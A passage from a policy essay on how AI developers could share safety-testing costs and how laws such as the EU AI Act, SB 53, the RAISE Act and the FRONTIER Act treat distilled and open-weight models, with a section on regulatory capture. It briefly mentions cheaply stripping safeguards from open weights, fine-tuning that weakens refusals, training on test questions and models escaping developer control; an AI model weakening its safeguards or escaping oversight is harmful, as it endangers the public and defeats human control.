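Followers pay in these systems because they cannot legally sell without the data. The same kind of requirement would solve the problem in the example of five labs that could each save 4 from a safety method costing 10. When contributions were voluntary, two labs could drop out and still benefit. If the law required every lab to pay an equal share before selling a model, each would pay 2.

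Few AI developers face comparable testing requirements. California's SB 53, for example, does not require a particular test. A follower therefore has no reason to buy a leader's results, because it can skip the test or read whatever the leader has published.

A testing requirement would also be harder to enforce against open-weight models. If a pesticide company does not pay, the EPA can cancel its registration, which stops further sales. A developer in Beijing that posts its weights online may not be selling anything in the country that wants the tests. That country could make cloud companies and business customers use only registered models, but it could not recall copies people had already downloaded.

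### When are two models the same?

Safety data on one company's malathion also applies to another's because the substance is the same. AI models vary much more, and whether a leader's tests are useful for assessing a follower's model depends on how the follower made it.

The closest parallel to a generic drug is a second company running identical weights. The companies that host Moonshot's Kimi K3, for instance, could all rely on one set of tests of its weights. A regulator could confirm the match by comparing digital fingerprints of the files. But hosts often compress a model to save memory, which changes the files and can slightly change the answers. Those hosts would need something like a generic maker's comparison study, in which both versions must score within a set margin of each other on the same tests. Each host would still have to test its own filters and account monitoring.

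Many companies would not have to supply their own test data. Under FIFRA, a company that buys a registered pesticide and mixes it into its own product does not have to supply or pay for data on the purchased ingredient, because its supplier has already done so. A start-up that builds an app on a leader's hosted model is in a similar position, since the price it pays for the model can include a share of the testing costs.

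At the other extreme, an independently trained model may match a leader's model on every benchmark and still respond differently to a jailbreak, so the leader's results are not evidence that the follower's model is safe. Similarly, two insecticides that kill the same pest can have very different effects on people.

Fine-tuned models lie between these cases, and small changes in training can have large effects. In Budathoki and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning a Gemma model on everyday instructions made it far more willing to answer harmful requests. Capabilities can change just as much. GLM-5.3 writes exploits far better than GLM-5.2, although Z.ai says the two share a base model. A regulator that accepted GLM-5.2's tests as evidence about GLM-5.3 would have missed this improvement, which was the most dangerous change.

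Under pesticide law, the EPA can review a product faster if it is "identical or substantially similar" to a registered one, or differs only in ways that would not significantly increase the risk. An AI regulator could similarly let a fine-tuned model rely on the original's tests if a short set of repeat tests showed no significant change in results on any dangerous subject. Deciding which differences count would be difficult. Chemists have well-established ways of identifying a substance, but companies still argue under REACH about whether two substances are the same, and ECHA ruled on two such disputes in 2022.

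A distilled model differs more from the original than most fine-tuned models do, because it has its own weights and may answer most of the requests the original refuses. The original's test results could help testers decide which dangerous skills to check for, but could not show that the distilled model is safe. A company that had copied a model through fake accounts would also be reluctant to cite the original's tests, since that would mean admitting the copying.

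### What developers could share

Developers can share the work of designing tests and safeguards more easily than they can share results.

| Safety work | Could developers share it? | What each would still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Threat models (accounts of how an attacker could use AI to cause harm) | Yes | Work out which steps its own model makes easier |
| Test sets | Yes, if a neutral tester keeps the questions private | Have its own model tested |
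| Separate filters | Mostly | Adjust them to its own service and try to defeat them |
| Probes | The method and examples | Train a new probe, because each one reads a particular model's internal activity |
| Results for a common base model | Partly | Repeat them after significant further training |
| Results of attacks on finished safeguards | No | Run the attacks again |

A neutral party needs to hold the test sets because a developer that has the questions can train on them. GLM-5.2, for instance, did much worse relative to Claude Opus 4.8 on CAISI's private programming test than on public science questions.

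Both FIFRA and REACH have rules for tests that nobody has done yet, and these suit AI better than the rules on existing data. When the EPA wants more data on a pesticide already on the market, its registrants can agree to produce the data jointly, with arbitration if they cannot settle the terms. REACH went further by requiring that, among its first registrants, only one company carry out each missing study for everyone who needed it, with ECHA choosing the company if they could not agree. AI developers could similarly share the cost of having a neutral organisation build a test, even if their models were not similar.

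How much sharing saves depends on whether most of the money goes into building the test or running it. If building costs €3 million and running costs €200,000 per model, three developers would spend €9.6 million separately and €3.6 million together. If the figures were reversed, sharing would only cut the total from €9.6 million to €9.2 million. Attacks on finished safeguards are closer to the second case, because the testers who attacked Anthropic's filters, for example, would have to repeat most of that work for another company's service.

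The formula for splitting costs would matter even more than it does for chemicals, because AI developers differ so much in size. In the earlier cost example, the large leader sold 6 billion units a year and the small follower sold 50 million. If they split a $60 million testing programme equally, the follower would pay $30 million, or $0.60 per unit. That is 15% of its price and more than its whole safety budget. Splitting the cost by units sold would reduce the follower's share to about $500,000, or one cent per unit.

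The periods in these laws are also too long for AI. Followers' models trail the leaders' by months, so even a one-year exclusive period could outlast the leader's advantage. An 18-month arbitration could end after both companies had replaced their models. Z.ai, for example, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 in August. A workable scheme would probably need to fix a price formula in advance and, as FIFRA does, let the follower sell while any dispute continued.

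### Would payment slow the spread of safety knowledge?

Safety research does the most good when every developer can use it, and a price might deter those who value it least. A period of exclusive use would be worse, because followers would have to repeat the tests, wait, or get special permission. Safety testing was already compulsory for pesticides, and Congress granted exclusive use to encourage companies to develop new ones. AI leaders already have strong commercial reasons to develop new models, so letting them keep safety data to themselves seems unlikely to benefit the public.

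A law can make companies pay to use a rival's safety data without restricting who can read it. Under the 1978 changes, the EPA can disclose pesticide safety data to the public, although foreign and multinational pesticide companies need the owner's consent. A rival pays when it uses the data to support its own application. Similarly, an AI law could let anyone study a leader's tests and require payment only from other developers that submitted them to a regulator as evidence.

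The leading labs now publish some of their safety work voluntarily, and an AI law that copied the American rule on published studies would give them a reason to stop. According to EPA's *Pesticide Registration Manual*, applicants can cite studies from the public literature for free. Under the same rule, an AI lab could charge its rivals for tests it gave only to the regulator, but not for tests it published. An AI law would have to treat published and unpublished tests alike, or pay labs in some other way for publishing.

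The EPA also lets applicants cite government studies for free. If CAISI or UK AISI built the tests with public money, developers would have no bill to dispute and small companies would face no surprise charges. Public money could also cover tests that mainly protect third parties, which the labs would not find worth buying even if they split the cost. But leaders and followers would both get the tests for free, and the government would have to keep up with models that change every few months.

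Sharing results has another drawback in AI. REACH bans repeat tests on vertebrates because each test harms animals, but repeating most AI tests harms nobody and can expose mistakes. On coding, for example, CAISI's private test placed GLM-5.2 well below where Z.ai had ranked it. If every developer relied on one company's results, an error in those results could go unnoticed in all of their models.

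## Would the same safety rules for every developer end free-riding?

A government can also require safeguards without making followers pay the leaders. If every developer must meet the same standard before selling a model, a follower can't undercut its rivals by skipping safeguards, and a careful firm doesn't lose customers for being careful.

In a hypothetical market with one leader and one follower, each firm makes a profit of $100 million without safeguards. Safeguards would cost each firm $10 million. A firm that skips them while its rival pays for them can cut its price and take $20 million of the rival's profit. Each model without safeguards also does an expected $40 million of harm to outsiders.

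| Who has safeguards | Leader's profit | Follower's profit | Harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $100 million | $100 million | $80 million |
| Leader only | $70 million | $120 million | $40 million |
| Both | $90 million | $90 million | $0 |

Each firm earns $30 million more by dropping its safeguards, whatever its rival does. If a law makes both firms keep them, the leader earns $20 million more than it did as the only careful firm, and the harm disappears. The follower could still copy the leader's capabilities and read its safety research. It would probably read more of that research, since it would need the methods to comply.

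Uniform safety rules can end free-riding only if they require real safeguards and cover fast followers. The regulator must also be able to detect and punish violations, including those by suppliers abroad.

### When a fine costs less than compliance

A firm that cares only about money complies if the fine, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, exceeds what it would save by breaking the rule. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission gained full enforcement powers in August 2026, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

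In the earlier cost example, the large leader had sales of $60 billion and would have saved $600 million a year by dropping its safeguards. Its maximum fine would be $1.8 billion, so it should comply if it expects at least a one-in-three chance of being fined that much each year. The small follower had sales of $200 million and would have saved $21 million. Its maximum fine would be €15 million, so it might pay the fine every year and still save money. But the Commission can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the EU market, which would worry a follower with European customers more than the fine.

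Testers can detect weak refusals on a hosted service by opening an account and trying to get past them. It is harder to verify how much computing power a developer used in training, and most of these laws use that amount to determine which developers they cover.

### What the laws require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single calculations such as a multiplication), counting any later fine-tuning, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. The law sets no particular standard for the framework, so a follower could comply with a minimal one and spend little on safeguards.

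New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators amended it in March 2026, and it now uses the same thresholds as California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

The EU's AI Act has two main levels of duties for developers of general-purpose models. The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, images or video. Its developer must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. None of these duties would stop a criminal from misusing the model. Above 10²⁵ operations, the act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", and the developer must also test it, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the weights from theft. These additional duties come closer to a common safety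 standard than California's do.

The main federal bill in Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), also starts at 10²⁶ operations. As introduced in July, it would add duties as developers grow:

| Developer | Size over the past 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents, normally within 72 hours |
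| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year to check that it does |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Also have a licensed organisation judge whether its protections are adequate, at least every six months |

The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, which California does not do. But only the very largest developers would need an outsider to confirm that their protections are good enough. One sponsor said the bill focuses "only on the handful of companies" at the top (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). A follower could therefore sell a similar model under less strict rules.

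Fines for breaking the reporting and audit rules could reach $1 million a day, and three weeks of fines at that rate would exceed what the small follower saves in a year. The bill would also stop states from imposing their own new duties on developers in these areas.

Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In October, a rival draft from Anthropic leaked. Hashim (2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*) called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic said it would revise part of the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

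China's main rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, have no computing threshold. A company that offers a chatbot to the public in mainland China must generally pass a security assessment and register with the authorities first. Under a 2024 technical standard, developers were supposed to check that their models refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions. The standard's list of risks mostly covers political content, discrimination, and commercial and personal rights, with little on weapons or cyberattacks.

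A refusal quota is also a poor measure of resistance to attack, as the adversarial tests of DeepSeek's V4-Pro showed. The Chinese rules apply to services for the public in mainland China, so they do not cover weights that a developer publishes for foreigners to run themselves.

### How a distilled model falls below the threshold

Legislators like computing-power thresholds because a developer knows before training whether the law will apply. A threshold also spares universities and small companies that could not build a dangerous model from scratch. But distillation and better training methods let a developer reach a given level of ability with less computing power.

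DeepSeek's V3, for example, uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, pre-training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about a third of the EU's systemic-risk threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. Followers' newer models are larger, and some may have crossed the EU threshold.

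The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them. It would require them to consider gains in efficiency, but those gains are mainly a reason to lower the computing threshold, because they allow developers to train a dangerous model with fewer operations.

New York's original RAISE Act covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It also covered smaller models distilled from them at a cost above $5 million, according to JD Supra. The March 2026 amendment removed the clause on distilled models.

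The lost clause also had gaps. It applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models, so a company that had spent only $10 million distilling one model would have been exempt. It described the student model as smaller than its teacher, which may not be true of a follower's model with trillions of parameters. A prosecutor would also have had to prove the distillation, which is hard even for the labs that can see the suspicious requests.

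### One leader and one student

Suppose two developers both have high revenue. The leader trains a model using just over 10²⁶ operations, and the follower distils it into a student model using 10²⁴ operations.

| Law | Leader's model | Student |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Systemic-risk duties | Documentation and copyright duties, fewer if open-source |
| California's SB 53 | Must publish and follow a safety framework | Not covered |
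| RAISE Act, original | Covered if computing cost over $100 million | Probably not covered |
| RAISE Act, amended | As in California | Not covered |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Duties depend on the developer's size | Not covered by the ordinary duties |
| China's 2023 rules | Assessment and registration if offered to the mainland public | The same |

The original RAISE Act would probably not have covered this student because it cost too little. If the leader paid $200 million for its computing power and the follower paid the same price per operation, the student cost $2 million, less than half of what the clause required.

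PPC Land reports that developers must count synthetic data generation along with pre-training and fine-tuning, so the student's total under the European rules might include some of the teacher's computing. If the teacher uses 500 billion parameters per token, at about two operations each, processing the 100 billion tokens Epoch AI estimated for MiniMax would take 10²³ operations and bring the student's total to 1.1 × 10²⁴. The highest estimate given earlier for Alibaba, 3.8 trillion tokens, would bring it to 4.8 × 10²⁴. Both totals are below 10²⁵, so the European result would stay the same.

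The student model would cross the computing threshold only if the teacher's training counted toward it. PPC Land describes the relevant computing as whatever contributes directly to updating the model's parameters. The teacher's training did not update the student's parameters, so under that description it would not count. Counting it would also be absurd, because a tiny classroom model trained on a few thousand of the leader's answers would face the same duties as the leader.

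### Modified and open-weight models

A follower can also start from someone else's open weights. In the EU, a company that modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on the developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. A company that adds 5 × 10²³ operations of distillation to an open model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ would use only a sixth, which is below the threshold. It could make the model much better at hacking, or much less likely to refuse, without taking on those duties. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

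The American laws count the computation used for original training and later changes together, so a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations would cross the threshold after another 2 × 10²⁵. It is less clear whether a start-up that lightly fine-tunes a model already above the threshold becomes a frontier developer itself.

Companies that only host such a model have no duties as frontier developers under the RAISE Act, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. If a New York company hosts a Chinese model without filters, the only company with duties under the act may be the model's developer in China.

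The EU also exempts open-source models from some documentation duties, unless they pose systemic risk. A developer loses the exemption if it charges for the model or makes commercial users pay for a licence, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. GLM-5.3 might not qualify, because Z.ai's licence restricts very large hosts. Without the exemption, Z.ai would have more paperwork, but it wouldn't have to add safeguards unless the model also counted as a systemic risk.

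### What a regulator can do after a download

EU law applies to any developer that places a model on the European market, wherever the developer is based. Foreign developers must usually appoint a representative in the EU, which gives the Commission someone to contact. Open-source developers need one only if their model poses systemic risk. The Commission can put much less pressure on a company that posts free weights and earns its money elsewhere than on one with European offices or paying customers.

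American law has similar limits. Z.ai is on the Entity List, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). But the listing does not stop American companies from downloading Z.ai's models.

The House investigators add that users can adapt a downloaded model, rename it and build it into other products, and can strip out GLM-5.3's safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. If so, a law requiring better refusal training in open-weight models would do little to stop a determined attacker. An effective rule would have to apply before release, for example by requiring developers to test how dangerous a model is without its safeguards and to withhold the weights if it is too dangerous. The FRONTIER Act goes a small way towards this by treating the release of weights as a change that can require a new risk assessment and public report.

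The bill's emergency powers would also let the Secretary of Commerce order the suspension of a model's development or use if the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. By default, the suspension order would also cover fine-tuned copies and any later model trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs. This is the only part of the bill that mentions models trained on another model's outputs. But the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act in concert with them. It would not cover a rival that had distilled the model independently, or any student model finished before the order.

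### Rules for buyers

Since regulators cannot recall the weights, some American lawmakers want to restrict their use. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of the two House committees proposed barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also want an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Without such a list, a contractor may not know that its software contains a renamed Chinese model.

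The China FIREWALL Act, the House bill for a government-wide ban, would also stop agencies from buying software that relies on Chinese models. Zhou points out that an American company could lose federal sales if its product is built on one, and that firms in regulated industries may avoid Chinese models as a precaution.

The Senate's proposed ban for the Defense Department would also cover models "substantially derived" from the listed developers' systems, including by distillation. Depending on how officials interpreted "substantially", it could affect an American lab such as Thinking Machines, which used data from Kimi K2.5.

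These measures would not equalise the cost of safeguards, because they depend on where a model comes from. Moonshot would lose the contract even if it built excellent filters, while an American developer with no filters could win it. A buyer could instead accept any model that passed a set of safety tests. Followers would then have a reason to invest in passing, and the government could also refuse an unsafe American model. Testing safeguards would not resolve the chairs' other worries, such as hidden behaviour and dependence on a rival power.

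Procurement rules also protect mainly the buyers. The House investigators cite public reports that someone used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model to break into several South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. The committees favour restrictions on Chinese AI and had reason to choose a striking case, but it illustrates a danger that procurement rules cannot stop, because the attacker was not seeking federal contracts.

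### Rules triggered by measured capability

A law could apply to any model that shows a dangerous skill in tests, regardless of how its developer trained it. The student in the example would be subject to the same rules as its teacher if it could write exploits equally well, but the rules wouldn't apply to a weak student.

The European Commission can already classify a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations as posing a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of models above that threshold. It can consider test results, the number of users and other evidence, and a panel of independent scientists can alert it to such models. For distilled models, this power matters more than any method of counting synthetic data toward the threshold.

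But somebody has to test the model first. A developer that wants to avoid the duties has a reason to test badly, since testers may find a skill only if they give the model the right tools and enough attempts. Government testing may be too late. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 came 20 days after Z.ai released the weights.

A regulator could use a low computing threshold to decide which models need a short test, and use the results to decide which need strong safeguards. The EU's 10²³ line would include the student and exclude most classroom projects. The developer would still know in advance whether it had to be tested, but not what the test would find. The regulator would need enough staff to run or check many more tests than it does now, and to update them as models improved.

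### Making developers pay for harm

Liability needs no threshold. If developers had to compensate everyone harmed as a result of their inadequate safeguards, they would have a reason to adopt any safeguard that cost less than the harm it prevented.

Liability gives a company less reason to keep safeguards when it cannot pay for all the harm it might cause. Suppose that skipping safeguards saves a small follower $21 million a year and adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of a disaster costing $5 billion. The added expected harm is $50 million a year, so a company that had to pay in full would keep the safeguards. But a follower with assets of only $500 million can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is $5 million a year and it would do better financially to skip them. Compulsory insurance could restore the incentive to keep safeguards, if an insurer were willing to price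 such a rare event.

A victim would also have to identify the model, and an attacker who runs GLM-5.3 privately leaves no record with Z.ai. Z.ai could argue that the attacker alone was to blame. Even a victim who won in an American court might struggle to collect from a company whose assets are in China.

The EU's new product liability directive addresses part of this problem. It covers software and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. When the manufacturer is outside the EU, victims can claim from the importer or the manufacturer's representative, so European companies that import AI products have a reason to ask about those products' safeguards. However, only individuals can claim, so a hacked company could not, and the directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. That exemption may well cover weights that a follower gives away, unless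 a court decides that giving them away is part of the follower's business.

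## Would uniform safety rules protect the leading labs from competition?

A rule that applies equally to every developer can still favour the largest ones, because they can spread the cost of complying over more sales. Critics of AI regulation suspect that some leading labs support it for this reason. They call this regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the regulated industry, or its largest firms, instead of the public.

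### Why a company might want regulation

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually seek out the regulation they get and are its main beneficiaries. He reasoned that cash from the government would attract new companies seeking a share, while limits on entry would keep them out. He therefore predicted that any industry with enough political power would try to control who can join it. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new major airline start since its creation in 1938.

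A rule with a good public purpose can also hold back a new competitor. In the early 1930s every American state limited the weight of trucks, which damaged roads and took freight from the railways. Stigler found stricter limits in states where railways carried goods over shorter distances and so competed more directly with trucks. States with more farm trucks or better roads allowed heavier loads. These three factors explained about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheeled trucks and a quarter for six-wheeled ones. Both the railways' interests and the condition of the roads seem to have influenced the limits.

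Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) describes how such motives combine. Baptists campaigned on moral grounds for laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Bootleggers, who sold it illegally, gained from the same laws because legal shops had to close. Politicians could please both groups while giving only the Baptists' reasons. Yandle concluded that industry and labour want "protection from competition, from technological change, and from losses" (quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2025). An AI lab could have both motives for supporting a safety rule. Its commercial motive would not prove the rule wrong, just as the bootleggers' profits did not prove that Sunday closing failed to reduce drinking.

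A company can even profit from a rule that raises its own costs, as Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, explain. They model a dominant firm with many small rivals. When a rule makes each unit more expensive for the rivals to produce, they produce less and the market price rises. The dominant firm gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost:

$$\Delta AC_{\text{leader}} < \frac{\Delta MC_{\text{rivals}}}{1 + \dfrac{\varepsilon}{(1-\sigma)\,\varepsilon_s}}$$

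The left side is the increase in the leader's average cost per unit. The right side is the price increase, which depends on how much the rule adds to the rivals' cost of making one more unit ($\Delta MC_{\text{rivals}}$). The leader's market share is $\sigma$, while $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon_s$ measure how strongly customers and rivals respond to a change in price. If the leader has 75% of the market, $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 and $\varepsilon_s$ is 2, the price rises by half of the rivals' extra cost. So if the rule costs rivals 40 cents per unit, the leader profits as long as its own cost rises by less than 20 cents.

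A leader that already meets the standard has no new costs. Salop and Scheffman note that a compulsory product standard can shut out rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing. But requiring Anthropic's latest kind of filter, which adds about 1% to running costs, would have only a small effect on price. For the small follower in the earlier cost example, the filter would add 2 cents per unit to costs, so the price would rise by about one cent.

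### How a fixed cost affects a small firm

Staff, tests and paperwork are mostly fixed costs, which the classic model does not cover. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* that earlier theory focused on costs that vary with output. A fixed cost doesn't make the next unit more expensive, so a company that stays in the market has little reason to produce less. Fixed costs reduce competition mainly by making companies leave or discouraging them from entering.

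Suppose that complying with a rule costs every developer $20 million a year, and that each keeps half of its sales revenue after paying to run its models:

| Yearly sales | Left after running costs | Compliance as a share of sales | Left after compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 billion | $30 billion | 0.03% | $29.98 billion |
| $200 million | $100 million | 10% | $80 million |
| $50 million | $25 million | 40% | $5 million |
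| $30 million | $15 million | 67% | −$5 million |

The smallest company would have to close, and the next smallest would have only $5 million for research. If compliance cost $1 million a year, close to The Future Society's estimate for a smaller model, all four could afford it. The objection is therefore much stronger against rules that require extensive testing than against rules that require a published report.

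### The accusation against Anthropic

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House "AI czar", accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". Sacks was replying to Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who had shared an essay about being "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). As a venture capitalist, Sacks also had an interest in the matter.

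Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Hoffman, an investor, defended the company and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the charge. Amodei argued that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers and pointed out that California's SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempts companies with revenue below $500 million from its main duties. This is a good answer for SB 53, but start-ups could still struggle if many states passed different laws without such an exemption.

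Some supporters of open-source AI make a similar accusation. In November 2025 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, which had released the open-weight Llama models, said that people seeking regulatory capture were using dubious studies to get open-source models "regulated out of existence". His complaint would apply even to a rule that cost very little, because a closed lab can monitor its customers or switch off a model, but a developer that has released its weights cannot, however much it spends.

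A law that required these abilities would therefore exclude open-weight models at little cost to closed labs, as in Salop and Scheffman's example of a product standard. But the abilities also protect the public, so excluding a model that could help people carry out serious attacks may be justified even though closed labs profit from it. If the excluded model is weak, the rule would mostly protect closed labs from competition.

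### What happened in other industries

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since May 2018, applies to companies of all sizes. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics firms, used by more than 27,000 websites. In the week after enforcement began, use of these suppliers for EU visitors fell by 15%. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17%, and Google and Facebook gained share. The overall effect faded by the end of 2018 but persisted in advertising.

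*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store. It attributed the loss of about a third of the available apps to GDPR and found that launches of new apps fell by half. Many apps earn almost nothing, so even a small compliance cost can outweigh their profits. A company that trains a model with trillions of parameters has a much larger budget, so these results probably overstate the effect of a similar burden on the followers.

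Safety rules have also burdened small firms in medicine and banking. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's view that large drug companies cope far better than small ones with the cost of proving a new drug safe and effective. Peltzman also thought the cost of the 2010 Dodd-Frank banking reforms had driven many smaller banks out of business. But he considered Stigler's thesis too absolute, and an essay in ProMarket also says Stigler's best-known sentence claims too much.

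Drug regulation is also an example of strict rules that did not protect incumbents. After the Hatch-Waxman Act let generic makers rely on the original company's trials, generics' share of American prescriptions rose from 19% in 1984 to 43% in 1996, according to a 1998 study by the Congressional Budget Office. State laws that let pharmacists substitute generics also contributed. Congress kept the safety standard for new drugs but spared followers the most expensive part of meeting it. This would be harder for AI, because one model's test results are often a poor predictor of another's.

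Stigler himself described a regulation that favoured small firms. When the American government limited oil imports in 1959, the smallest refineries received import quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed, and the largest received 3.8%. Stigler attributed this to small firms having more influence in politics than in the market. Consumers still paid for the quotas through higher prices. An industry can therefore capture a regulation without its largest firms gaining the most.

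### The bill that Anthropic circulated

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. If Anthropic wanted to burden smaller rivals, the draft should have contained demanding rules. Hashim found it weaker than the FRONTIER Act in several ways:

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Need a licence | Register and certify themselves |
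| Stopping a dangerous model | The Secretary of Commerce can order it | The Commerce Department must persuade a federal court |
| Later changes to standards | The department sets minimum requirements for safety frameworks | The department cannot set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model |
| State laws on frontier AI | Largely overridden | Largely overridden; states also cannot suspend a model over catastrophic risk |

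According to Stanciuc, the draft would let a court block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The judge would have to consider how blocking the model would harm its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

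Labs could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. But Hashim said the draft had better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security and the risks of automated AI research.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the damage thresholds came from California law and that courts should guard against abuse of the power to halt a model. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) answered that some AI disasters would be irreversible, so the government should be able to withdraw a model first and argue in court afterwards. He took the draft as a sign that Anthropic was putting its business interests first.

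The draft also fell short of Anthropic's earlier position. In June the company had told Congress not to block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to The American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026). Cimino promised to revise the clause on state laws. Amodei went further on 7 December. He admitted that the clause was too broad and that Anthropic should not have presented the draft as if it were a complete bill, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). He said Anthropic would support mandatory tests and audits, employee-like access for evaluators, and federal rules that serve mainly as a minimum.

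Capture by strict rules does not fit this draft, because a small company could meet the evaluation requirement at relatively little cost by hiring the cheapest evaluator. Capture by weak rules fits better, since Anthropic would have gained protection from state laws and sudden government orders. But American followers would have gained much of the same protection, so the draft would have done little to shield Anthropic from their competition.

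Anthropic also had a reason unrelated to competitors to fear the government. It had lost sales of two models during the June dispute over a jailbreak, and it was fighting the Pentagon in court. Hashim quotes Mowshowitz's judgement that the company worried more about enforcement against itself than about the government's ability to enforce rules on everyone. That fear explains the high bar for blocking a model better than it explains why evaluators would need no licence.

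### Labs on both sides

Leading labs have disagreed about strict safety rules, which suggests that such rules don't reliably protect them all from competition. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety measures for very expensive models. Anthropic asked for changes and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it. More recently, Anthropic split from its main rivals over a Massachusetts proposal to have independent evaluators assess large developers' models every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

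The split is evidence against a joint plan by the leaders to keep others out, but a single company could still seek an advantage. Anthropic's main commercial rivals are other large labs, and rules that match its existing practices could cost them more than they cost Anthropic. In an essay on 30 November, Amodei warned that large technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). His proposals got a chilly reception outside Anthropic (Terry, 2026, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*).

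Anthropic supports chip controls, which restrain Chinese competitors whatever safeguards they use. The controls therefore resemble Stigler's control of entry more closely than safety rules do. Anthropic's national-security argument for them may still be right, but they deserve at least as much scrutiny for regulatory capture as a testing requirement does.

### Exemptions and the followers they miss

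Lawmakers can protect small firms by exempting them, but the exempt firms may include the followers whose weak safeguards prompted the rule. Take the developer in the table above with sales of $200 million, and suppose that $15 million of its $20 million compliance cost is for outside tests:

| Rule | Cost to the follower | Does the rule cover its dangerous models? |
|---|---|---|
| Same duties for everyone | $20 million (10% of sales) | Yes |
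| Exemption below $500 million in revenue | Nothing | No |
| Same duties, with free public tests | $5 million (2.5% of sales) | Yes |

Revenue is a poor measure of danger, especially for open-weight models, because a developer that gives its weights away may earn little from a model that millions of people use. A follower that distils a leader's model could also stay below a spending limit, because copying lowers development costs.

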